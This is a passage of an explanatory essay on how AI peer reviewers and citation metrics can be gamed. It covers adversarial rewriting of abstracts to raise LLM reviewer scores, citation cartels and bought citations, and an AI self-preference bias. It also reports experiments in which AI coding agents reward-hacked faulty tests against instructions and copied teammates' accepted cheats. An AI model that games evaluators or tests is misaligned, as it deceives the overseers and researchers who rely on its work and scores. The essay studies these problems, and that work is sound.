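| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Feedback and repetition explain much of the difference from Baumann's result. When Yang and colleagues tried single-pass laundering on a subset of the papers, it gained only 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5. An AI agent that revised repeatedly, aiming only to improve the paper, gained 0.90 and 0.55 respectively. An author who repeatedly revises a paper using a chatbot's criticism may therefore gain a good part of the advantage without meaning to game the evaluation.

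In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) changed only the abstract, searching for paraphrases that raised the score while keeping the meaning. The method raised scores from three AI reviewers on papers from five machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Human raters confirmed that the paraphrases kept their meaning and read naturally.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, ran a cheaper search on 100 papers. It took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a 10-page conference paper. The main results cover 80 rejected conference submissions, half written by people and half by AI. With Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers, about 38% of the papers scored significantly higher after the system rewrote the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. The papers that gained rose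 by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

Those two averages leave out the papers for which the method failed, so they aren't comparable with Yang's 1.21. The 38% also needs some discounting, because it counts a paper as a success if any of three rewriting strategies worked, and one of the three exaggerated the paper's claims. Each strategy had to pass a statistical test, which one with no effect would pass about one time in 20. With three tries, up to 14% of papers could pass by luck. The method did less well on 20 published papers from the journal Nature Communications, succeeding for 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT. The 5% is one paper, which is what chance would produce.

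### How much of the gain is luck?

AI scores vary from run to run, so some papers will score higher the second time even if nobody edits them. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) measured this variation in *Review Arcade*. They put 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, through ten rounds of AI review and editing. The open model Qwen3.6-35B did both, scoring papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers also scored the unedited papers repeatedly for comparison.

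| Treatment | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Looser editing instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edit allowed, even made-up results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

With cosmetic edits, 36% of papers rose, compared with 27% with no edits. Editing also reduced the share that fell by six percentage points. The effect was statistically significant but small. It was larger among papers that human reviewers had rejected, of which 42% rose and 19% fell. The looser instructions, which Hatzel and colleagues based on Baumann's, had no significant effect.

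Allowing the model to invent results didn't help much either. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its training discouraged it from fabricating evidence, or that the changes introduced contradictions that the next review criticised. The second explanation would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean the reviewer was responding to more than tone.

Yang's system did so much better because it discarded revisions that made the reviews worse, while Hatzel's kept every edit of a permitted type. Discarding failures does help, and any author could do it. But it can also inflate the measured gain, because a version may win partly by drawing a lucky set of reviews. If a paper's average score varies by about 0.3 points between sets of reviews, the best of eight identical copies would beat the typical copy by about 0.4 points. Scoring the winner again with fresh reviews removes this error, so a gain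 measured without that step deserves some scepticism.

I doubt that luck explains all of Yang's 1.21 points, however. The system had to improve the content of the reviews as well as the score, and single-pass laundering gained something without any selection. I think a determined author with a good model could gain between half a point and a point from the AI reviewers in these tests, and a casual author rather less. Half a point matters at a conference where many papers sit close to the acceptance line.

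### Newer models, confidence and novelty

The strictest tests used models that are already old, so later work on newer ones is a useful check. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in opposite directions along six dimensions. For example, one version made bolder claims of novelty and another made more cautious ones. The five reviewers included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

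The effects were smaller and less consistent than Yang's. Across all the reviewers, emphasizing the reported evidence more raised scores by 0.29 points on average, and emphasizing it less lowered them by 0.30. Bolder novelty claims raised scores by 0.19, and cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. Fancier vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference. Combining all six changes raised scores substantially when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. A stricter review prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points overall, but it didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

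The reviewers also differed. Rewriting papers to sound more modest lowered scores by about 0.3 points with Claude Sonnet 5 but didn't lower them with GPT-5.5. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that rhetoric doesn't always raise scores and sometimes lowers them. The averages for each dimension come from rewrites that made one planned change and didn't search for whatever raised the score, so the smaller effects don't prove that newer models are harder to game. They do suggest that authors can't expect to gain much from a general rule such as "sound bolder".

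Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found that confident language had a more consistent effect. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers in more and less confident language, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, systematically favoured the more confident versions. Making the English more or less like a native speaker's had much smaller effects, which varied by model.

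The cautious versions differed from the original papers in hedging much more than the confident versions did. The originals had about 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. Much of the difference in scores may therefore be a penalty for heavy hedging, with little reward for confident wording. That would fit the novelty result above, where caution lowered scores more than boldness raised them. It also makes the bias seem a little less unreasonable, because hedging every other sentence does weaken a paper's claims.

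In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kayvan Kousha and Mike Thelwall (2026) looked for similar patterns in published work. They studied the scores that three models, ChatGPT-4o, 4o-mini and 5-mini, gave to 99,277 REF articles based on their titles and abstracts. Abstracts with longer words received significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 28 of the 34 subject areas, while the department's average REF score, used as a proxy for expert judgement, rose with word length in only 11.

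Part of that gap comes from using departmental averages. In clinical medicine, sentence length correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.266 and with departmental averages at 0.039. Dividing the second figure by 0.226, the ceiling for that field, raises it to about 0.17, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles with individual scores, sentence length correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.306 and with the human scores at 0.150, although the human scores were Thelwall's own estimates, not a medical panel's.

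In a second study, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall compared abstracts with and without phrases such as "for the first time". About one in six abstracts had such a phrase, and these scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the REF's four-point scale. Because ChatGPT's averages cluster tightly, even this small difference can move an article a long way up the ranking. The difference was largest for originality and close to zero for rigour in medicine and the physical sciences.

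Neither study shows that the wording caused the higher scores. Some articles that claim to be first really are, and may score higher for that reason. The experiments make a causal effect more plausible, but they mostly used machine-learning papers and full texts. Fancy vocabulary was associated with higher scores in the REF data, but it had almost no effect on scores when Li, Wang and colleagues varied it deliberately. Some of the REF pattern probably reflects the kind of research that uses long words.

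### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

An obvious reply to the rewriting experiments is that the papers got better. Reviewers are supposed to reward clarity, and a good discussion section can help a reader see what a result means. If an author pays $1 for an AI system to make a muddled paper readable, everyone who reads it benefits.

Some evidence counts against this. In the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, new abstracts raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, which clearer writing should affect most. The most effective strategy made the abstracts slightly less fluent, by a standard computer measure. Yang and colleagues likewise found that reframing a paper's contribution worked better than polishing its sentences.

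One of Yang's examples is hard to defend as better communication. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a paper 3 out of 10 and listed six weaknesses, including that it used only two datasets. The rewritten paper described the same two datasets as complementary. The new review listed this as a strength, and the score rose to 6. It also omitted three of the six weaknesses and described the other three more mildly, though the rewrite had fixed none of them.

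Still, an example chosen for its clarity is weak evidence about the typical paper, and a human reviewer might have been swayed by the same wording. Hatzel and colleagues propose the decisive test: have human reviewers score both versions. The rewriting would look like ordinary improvement if the experts' scores rose as much as the AI scores, but it would be gaming if only the AI scores rose. Kaneko's raters checked that the meaning had stayed the same, not whether an expert would think more highly of the paper.

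Another reply is that people are no better. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite several studies in which language proficiency and writing style influenced human reviewers, and every guide to academic writing tells authors to stress what is new. Baumann and colleagues answer that human weaknesses differ from one reviewer to the next and partly cancel out, whereas one rewriting strategy can work on many AI reviewers at once. (The rewritten papers also become more alike, which is a separate cost.)

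The evidence for that answer is mixed. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tailored an abstract to one model and tested it on another, it succeeded less often, but when it did succeed, the gains were about as large. Li, Wang and colleagues found effects that changed in size and even direction from reviewer to reviewer, which suggests that AI models' preferences vary more than Baumann's argument implies.

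A stronger reason to treat the two differently is that authors can practise on a model. The $1 search collected six reviews of each of 20 abstracts, 120 in all, before the author submitted anything. No human reviewer would read 20 drafts, and authors rarely know who their reviewers will be. A conference can keep its model and prompt secret, but the transfer results suggest that practising on a similar model still helps. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking the system.

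### Can any evaluator resist gaming?

Baumann and colleagues argue that no AI system should write reviews until it can resist gaming, and that conferences should test a system with attacks before adopting it. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, agrees that gaming is a serious problem but considers the goal unreachable. Hullman argues that scientific quality doesn't reduce to a short, stable list of features that a machine can detect. Any AI reviewer must therefore rely on proxies, and Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that authors will shift their effort towards them.

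Hullman's argument applies to more than writing style. Developers of AI reviewers have proposed checking whether researchers registered their study plan in advance, or whether a result holds when other analysts make different reasonable choices. These criteria look more substantial than a confident tone, but researchers can tailor their work to them too. If reviewers reward results that hold under every variation, Hullman expects researchers to avoid promising methods whose early gains are inconsistent. She suggests that such a rule might have hurt early work on language models.

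The two positions are closer than they sound. Baumann and colleagues sometimes ask for "non-gameability", which Hullman is right to call impossible in any strict sense. But their formal condition is only that a system must not be *trivially* manipulable, and a rewrite that costs $0.25 is trivial. A reviewer that only skilled authors can game is still better than one that anyone can game. Hullman's argument shows that no test can certify an AI reviewer as permanently safe, but the experiments suggest that some reviewers are harder to game than others.

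It also matters what authors have to do to raise the score. Hullman separates basic integrity checks, such as whether the references exist and whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, from judgements of scientific value. An author who "games" the integrity checks by supplying real references and working code has done what the checks are meant to encourage. A computer check of a formal proof is stricter still, because a false step fails however confidently it is written. But such checks don't measure whether a theorem is important, and most of the judgements that decide careers are about importance.

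### The price of a higher score

Gaming citation counts takes years. A researcher who wants ten more self-citations has to publish papers to put them in, and one who wants citations from other people needs willing colleagues. The evidence also stays in public databases, where anyone can recalculate an h-index without self-citations. This is why Baccini and colleagues could detect the Italian response from the outside.

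An author working alone can raise a paper's AI score in minutes, before anyone else has seen the paper. The submitted version looks like ordinary academic writing, and the earlier drafts stay on the author's computer. Kaneko found that AI reviews of manipulated papers were less predictable to a language model than other AI reviews, which is a possible sign of manipulation. Paraphrasing every submission before review also removed part of the advantage. Neither method is likely to catch an author who has only followed a chatbot's advice.

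In other respects citations are more vulnerable. Self-citations add up over a career, while rewriting a paper brings a single gain. Yang and colleagues found that when a paper's experiments had concrete gaps, its score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5, however long the system kept trying. Organisers who suspect gaming can also rescore every paper with a different model, but they can't redo the citations.

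In the abstract experiments, the rewriting method succeeded for more than half the papers that the AI had first rejected, but for fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Rewriting therefore tends to move weak papers up towards the middle, where an evaluator most needs to tell papers apart.

Money could widen the differences further. On one paper that had resisted the standard search, Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about 17 times as much and gained roughly another point. But that is still only about $17, which most researchers could afford if a promotion depended on it. Those who lose out are more likely to be researchers who don't know the method works or who think it is cheating.

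## Could groups collude to raise one another's AI scores?

Groups have little reason to collude over an AI score that depends only on a paper's text, because an author can rewrite the text without help. By contrast, an editor or researcher who wants more citations usually has to cooperate with, pressure or pay someone else.

### How four Brazilian journals traded citations

Starting in 2009, Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva, then editor of the medical journal Clinics, and several other Brazilian editors published articles containing hundreds of references to papers in each other's journals. Groups of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their metrics are called citation cartels. Retraction Watch, quoting a report in Nature, explains that each article avoided citing its own journal, so checks for excessive self-citation missed the scheme. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Punishment for citation stacking*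 reports that Rocha-e-Silva blamed Capes, the Brazilian agency that evaluates graduate programmes, for relying too heavily on impact factors.

Because the impact factor covers only two years of articles, one long review can shift it. Suppose a journal published 100 articles in those years and they drew 200 citations, for an impact factor of 2.0. If a partner journal publishes a review that cites 60 of those articles, the impact factor rises to 260 ÷ 100, or 2.6. If four journals of this size each publish one review with 60 references to each of the other three, each journal gains 180 citations and its impact factor rises to 3.8.

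The scheme even improves a journal's self-citation rate. If 40 of its original 200 citations came from the journal itself, the rate falls from 20% to about 11% after its partners add 180 more.

Thomson Reuters, which calculated impact factors at the time, eventually wrote a program to find concentrated bursts of citations from one journal to another. In June 2013 it suspended the impact factors of 14 journals, including the four Brazilian ones, for a year. Rocha-e-Silva lost the editorship of Clinics the next month, and the journal retracted some of the articles. He told Nature that "a few others" had taken part and escaped.

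### Coerced and bought citations

Editors can also pressure authors. In 2012 Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong published a survey of US academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. One in five said an editor had coerced them by asking for more citations to the journal without naming relevant articles or suggesting that the paper had missed any. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Journal Editors Coerce Authors to Self Cite* (2012) reports that 86% thought this was wrong, but 57% said they would add such citations.

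*Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) later surveyed 18 disciplines. According to *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, 14.1% of the roughly 12,000 respondents had experienced coercion by editors. The true rate may be lower, because only about 11% of the people contacted replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* also describes a smaller survey in which 22.7% of 220 researchers said a reviewer had pressed them to cite the reviewer's own work unnecessarily.

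Fong and Wilhite expected coercion to spread within a discipline, because journal rankings are relative. When one journal climbs, rivals that do nothing fall, so their editors come under pressure to coerce too, even without any agreement between editors. When The Scholarly Kitchen asked Wilhite whether the 2012 responses showed any sign of cartels, Wilhite said they didn't and that self-citation would be much easier to organise than a cartel.

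Buying citations is easier still. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name and uploaded them to preprint servers, which host papers before journal review. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. The researchers then paid a company $300 for 50 more citations, which arrived in five papers within 40 days. Four of those papers appeared in a chemistry journal's special issue, though the invented scientist worked on fake news.

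Language models have since made such papers easy to produce. For *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers from five accounts that they suspected of selling citations. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, and 224 of one author's 436 citations came from these groups. The method captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that appear identical may differ in the references it missed. Matches also occur innocently. The same search of nearly 35,000 physics papers, in a dataset that also omits many references, found 309 groups, most of them very small.

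A suspicious citation doesn't prove that the person it benefits paid for it. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a case in which nobody knows who uploaded the fake papers. The researchers who gained most from the citations deny any involvement and say they reported the articles themselves.

### How to find a cartel

Journals in the same field cite each other heavily for good reasons, so a dense cluster of citations proves nothing. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, first work out how many citations to expect and then look for groups that far exceed it. Their algorithm, CIDRE, has four steps:

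1. It estimates how many citations each journal would normally send to every other, given their fields and sizes.
2. It keeps only the links where the real number is improbably high and more than half of the citations go to papers from the previous two years, which count towards the impact factor.
3. It drops every journal that neither gives nor receives more than 15% of its citations through those links, and repeats this until no more journals drop out.
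4. It flags each connected group that remains if the members exchanged more than 50 citations.

In a hypothetical field with 12,000 citations in a year, journal A gives 1,000 of them and journal B receives 600, or 5% of the total. If A cited the field's journals in proportion to their size, B would get about 50 citations from A. It gets 180, which is 18% of what A gives and 30% of what B receives, so both journals stay in the group.

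Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals and compared the results with 22 groups that the impact factor's publisher had suspended. CIDRE detected 12 of the 22, including 11 in or before the year they were suspended. Some misses came from gaps in the data. One suspended group depended on two retracted papers missing from the database, and CIDRE detected the group once the researchers added those papers back. Standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22.

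CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that the publisher never suspended. Some look innocent. Two crystallography journals required anyone who used a certain program to cite the paper describing it, which sent 594 citations to a third journal. The Keats-Shelley Journal publishes an annual bibliography, and one edition supplied more than half of the impact factor of seven literary journals. Others are harder to excuse. In one pair of mathematics journals with the same chief editor, 107 of the 126 authors whose papers cited the partner journal had never cited it before.

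The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 159 were cartels. The hit rate is also uncertain because it measures agreement with the publisher's own detector, which could have missed cartels or led to innocent journals being punished. Kojaku and colleagues advise using CIDRE to select cases for experts to examine.

Suspension seems to have worked, at least for a while. CIDRE had flagged seven of the suspended groups for several years beforehand, but it flagged no suspended group a year afterwards. The editors may have stopped, or they may have found a method that CIDRE doesn't detect. But Palmer's *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation* reports that the publisher left a record 66 journals off its list in 2013 for self-citation or stacking, and that only 37 were first-time offenders. The other 29 had presumably been punished before without lasting effect.

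Bought citations are harder to trace than traded ones because the payment doesn't appear in the citation network. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking for authors whom many papers each cite many times. Some Nobel laureates are also cited this way, but these bulk citations make up a small part of their total. Google Scholar publishes no such warning, and Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign that it had acted on the problem.

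### Reviewer rings at computer science conferences

Peer review has cartels too, which the computer scientist Michael Littman described in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021). Conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers but let reviewers bid for the papers they want to assess. Members of a ring tell each other the titles of their submissions, conceal their connections, bid for each other's papers and write glowing reviews.

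Conference organisers can in principle look for collusion in the same way that journal cartels are found, by checking whether two people bid for or praise each other's papers more often than their specialisms would predict. But a journal receives hundreds of citations a year, while a reviewer may assess only five or six papers for a conference. With so few reviews, two favourable ones in each direction could come from a collusion ring or from a small field in which everyone knows the subject.

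An AI reviewer should make it harder for reviewers to collude, because it has no submissions of its own that need favourable reviews in return and no papers that need citations. AAAI added an AI review to the human ones, so each paper received at least one review that no ring of reviewers had written. The AAAI survey didn't measure collusion, so this benefit is still a prediction.

### When would partners help with an AI score?

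Colluding researchers can help raise one another's scores if the AI evaluator uses information that other people supply, such as citations. Some of the models tested on SciTaste-Bench could look up bibliometric data, and an evaluator with the same tools might reward an author for citations bought at $6 each. Nobody has yet shown this happening, but citation sellers would not need any new techniques.

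Groups could also trade reputation. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites several studies in which AI reviewers favoured well-known authors and elite institutions. Researchers already list people who contributed nothing as authors, sometimes in exchange for a place on another paper, and Fong and Wilhite note that a prestigious name may win a kinder review. The AI bias and the trade in authorship are both documented, but it is conjecture that anyone trades names to impress an AI evaluator. Organisers could remove the incentive by hiding authors' names from it.

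The third possibility is an AI system that reads the other reviews and advises the area chair. A ring's praise would then influence the advice as well as the average score. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied the summaries that area chairs write to justify their recommendations. For the same reviewer scores, area chairs who had AI help were more likely to recommend acceptance than those who had none, while summaries written entirely by AI tended to be harsher. Area chairs therefore don't seem to be simply passing on a model's verdict. The study didn't look at rings, so we don't know whether one could mislead such a system.

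### Do AI evaluators favour AI-written papers?

An AI evaluator's self-preference could have some of the effects of a cartel. Authors who write with the evaluator's model, or a similar one, would get higher scores without any agreement between them, even if they had never heard of the bias.

In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers significantly higher scores, but human judges didn't prefer them. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so the agent reported predicted results, with a cap to stop it claiming bigger improvements than the matching human paper.

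DeepSeek models wrote the papers and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the main reviewer, so this isn't self-preference in the strict sense. The pattern also held with other reviewing models. The reviewers may have given higher scores to papers with features that AI-written papers share, such as concise sentences and a varied vocabulary. The distinction hardly matters to a human author who loses out, but it matters to an organiser because switching to a different company's model wouldn't remove the bias.

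Sharma and colleagues tested for favouritism at real conferences, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. They counted a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had written more than 15% of it. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

| | Unaided review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

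AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards all papers, and AI-assisted papers appeared to benefit by an extra 0.38 points. Sharma and colleagues found that this apparent favouritism arose because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.1 points to every strong paper and 0.8 to every weak one. If 20% of unaided papers are weak, unaided papers gain 0.24 points on average. If 75% of AI-assisted papers are weak, those papers gain about 0.63. These gains almost exactly match the differences in the table, although the reviewers paid no attention to who used AI.

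The two studies don't really conflict. Sharma and colleagues mostly observed people who used AI for part of a paper or review, while Li, Gu and colleagues tested papers and reviews written entirely by AI. The second case is closer to an official AI evaluator judging papers from automated research systems. AI favoured AI-written papers in a simulation, but the best evidence from actual conferences doesn't show this when people use AI in the ordinary way, for only part of a paper or review.

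### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Fong and Wilhite's account of coercion, in which one editor's success tempts the next, more closely resembles the behavior of AI agents that do research than of those that judge it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fit the faulty answer, which the instructions forbade. Agents in a team could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

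When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. This pattern appeared in every OpenAI model and two open models across the 17 experiments, which included 20,111 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may show agents a method that works. The evidence supports both. Permission matters, because adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, though that is still a large majority. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no teammate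 gave a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

By contrast, CIDRE flagged none of the journals a year after their suspension. Their editors had something to lose and knew that someone was watching. Vaid's agents lost nothing when a cheat was rejected, and the method stayed visible afterward. If AI agents write papers and can read accepted papers along with their reviews, they might copy tricks that got weak work accepted. Publishing examples of caught cheating, which warns human researchers, could teach the agents how to cheat.

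Vaid did not test whether AI evaluators copy each other's scores or collude to favour anyone, so the idea that they might is conjecture. The experiments covered only programming tasks, each with a faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat. In the largest networks, of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

### Can network analysis find favouritism inside a model?

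CIDRE needs links between named parties. Citations are public, so it can still find groups that buy or trade them to influence an AI evaluator. A similar search could trace cheating through a team of agents if the team's operator logs which agent read what. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Self-preference leaves no such trail, because one evaluator scores every paper and the favoured authors have no connection with each other. But we can still compare what happened with what we would expect if we look at links from the models that write papers to the models that judge them.

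Suppose models X and Y each write 50 papers and both score all 100. X gives its own papers an average of 7.0 and Y's papers 6.0. Y gives both sets 5.5. X's generosity alone can't explain this, because it would raise both sets equally. Better papers by X can't explain it either, unless Y failed to notice the difference. The remaining gap is:

(7.0 − 6.0) − (5.5 − 5.5) = 1.0

This is the same calculation that gave Sharma and colleagues their 0.38, but with specific models in place of "AI-assisted" and "unaided". It can produce false alarms for the same reason theirs did. We also can't tell from the gap which evaluator is at fault, since X might be right about its papers and Y might be too harsh on work that isn't in its own style.

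The test would not detect a bias that X and Y share. If both add a point to anything an AI wrote, the gap between them is zero. Li, Gu and colleagues detected the bias in their simulation only because they included human-written papers and human judges.

On real submissions, the test depends on knowing which model wrote each paper, and even detectors that only separate AI text from human text disagree widely. Organisers can avoid that problem by commissioning papers in which several models and people write up the same results, then testing the evaluator on them before it scores real submissions. Investigators could not test a citation network in advance this way and had to wait for the cartel to act.

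## Do AI scores favour some fields, topics or authors?

AI scores differ systematically between fields, topics and countries, and at least some of those differences are bias. It is hard to tell which, because some groups of papers may really be better than others and the experts whose judgments the AI scores are compared with have their own biases. Bibliometricians faced a simpler version of this problem with citations and partly solved it.

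### Correcting citation counts for field

Raw citation counts mislead across fields because some fields cite far more than others. Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a new crown indicator*, followed papers published in 1999 until the end of 2008. By then the average paper in biochemistry and molecular biology had 28.9 citations, and the average mathematics paper had 3.4. This gap isn't evidence that the biochemists did better work, because fields differ in how long their reference lists are, how old the cited work is and how much of their literature the databases cover.

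Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1 means the paper is average for its field. The correction can be large. In *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012), papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) averaged 14.46 citations and papers from the University of Massachusetts Medical School averaged 14.37. After normalisation, MIT scored 2.17 and the medical school scored 1.40, because medical papers usually attract more citations than engineering papers.

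### A dispute about averages

Most departments publish in several fields, so an evaluator has to combine papers with different field averages. Suppose paper A has 6 citations in a field where the average is 2, and paper B has 20 in a field where the average is 20. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

mean of ratios = (6 ÷ 2 + 20 ÷ 20) ÷ 2 = (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.0

ratio of sums = (6 + 20) ÷ (2 + 20) = 26 ÷ 22 = 1.18

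Averaging the two papers' ratios puts them at twice the world average, while the ratio of sums puts them only 18% above it. The ratio of sums is also an average of 3 and 1, but it weights each paper by its field's average, so B counts ten times as much as A. A's success barely affects the result because papers in its field receive few citations.

Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies, which evaluates research for universities and governments, used the ratio of sums for more than a decade and called it the crown indicator. Opthof and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Caveats for the journal and field normalizations*, attacked the method. Their main example was an Amsterdam professor of biomedical engineering who published in both engineering and medical journals. The professor scored 0.71 with the ratio of sums, which looks poor, but 0.91 with the mean of ratios, which was not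 significantly below the world average. (They compared papers with others in the same journal, not the same field, but the arithmetic is the same.)

One of their arguments, that the Leiden method broke the rule that division comes before addition, was weak. Van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2010), in *Rivals for the crown*, replied for Leiden that this rule governs how to read a formula, not which formula to choose. But they accepted that there was no good reason to give some fields more weight than others, a point Jonas Lundberg had already made in 2007. Moed (2010), in *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre*, defended the old method, which treats a group's papers as a single body of work.

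Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) showed in a theoretical paper why the weights matter for policy. In their example, a faculty can buy new equipment for either its chemists or its physicists. Each group has 100 papers and is exactly average for its field, with 5 citations per paper in chemistry and 10 in physics. The equipment would raise the chemists' citations by 80% or the physicists' by 60%. Under the mean of ratios, the faculty would score 1.40 if it chose the chemists and 1.30 if it chose the physicists. The ratio of sums would favour the physicists, by 1.40 to 1.27, but only because physicists cite more.

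The mean of ratios can let a few very recent papers raise a score sharply. Van Raan and colleagues describe a researcher with 53 papers whose score rose from 0.78 to 1.28 under the new method. Most of the difference came from three papers published in the final year, which had 10 citations between them at an age when most papers have almost none. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out the newest papers. The choice of method hardly matters for countries, where the two methods correlated at 0.99, but it matters more for research groups, where the correlation was 0.85.

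Leiden switched to the mean of ratios, but a single highly cited paper could distort it. In the 2011/2012 ranking, the University of Göttingen came second out of 500 universities because one paper from 2008 had more than 16,000 citations. Without that paper, it would have come 219th. Leiden therefore preferred to measure the share of a university's papers that are among the 10% most cited in their field and year. By that measure, Göttingen came 238th.

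There is no settled definition of a field, and one may be impossible. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, give the example of information science, which gets fewer citations than the life sciences. Within information science, scientometrics gets more citations than library science, and within scientometrics, work on citations gets more than work on co-authorship. Correcting for every such difference would eventually leave nothing to measure. Waltman and van Eck conclude that how finely to divide fields is a value judgement. By 2018 the Leiden Ranking distinguished about 4,000 fields, which an algorithm had formed by grouping papers linked by citations.

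### Which research gets higher AI scores?

AI scores also differ between fields, but not in the same pattern as citations. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields on the REF's four-point scale, using only titles and abstracts. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest averages in every year they sampled between 2003 and 2023, while veterinary science was near the bottom. Mathematics ranked alongside biochemistry even though it attracts far fewer citations.

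Newer articles scored higher than older ones in all 26 fields. Some of the difference may reflect real progress, but an evaluator that isn't given an article's date can't credit it for having been original at the time.

Scores also varied with the first author's country. Articles with Canadian first authors tended to score higher in every field, as did those from most other large publishing countries, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no consistent advantage. The input to ChatGPT included no names or addresses, so any national difference had to come from the text, for example the topic, place names, English or quality of the work. Year, country and abstract length together explained an average of only 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

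Longer abstracts went with higher scores in all 26 fields. Thelwall and Kurt suspect that much of this is harmless, because case reports and summaries for local practitioners tend to have short abstracts. One of their examples is an article about dental disease in pet rabbits, from a German journal for practising vets. Among articles that universities chose for the REF, Kousha and Thelwall found that longer abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 22 of the 34 subject areas but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine. The departments' average REF scores rose with abstract length in only three areas and fell in 12, so experts don't seem to share any preference ChatGPT has for long abstracts.

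The most detailed evidence on topics comes from Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*. The study covers 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals that belong to one publisher, MDPI. Two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each article five times. Working from titles and abstracts, GPT-OSS gave articles in the journal Viruses an average of 2.69 and those in Medicina 2.21, a gap of almost half a grade. Some words were also much more common in its higher-scoring articles:

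| Word in the title or abstract | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Differences between journals don't fully explain this, because similar patterns appeared within individual journals.

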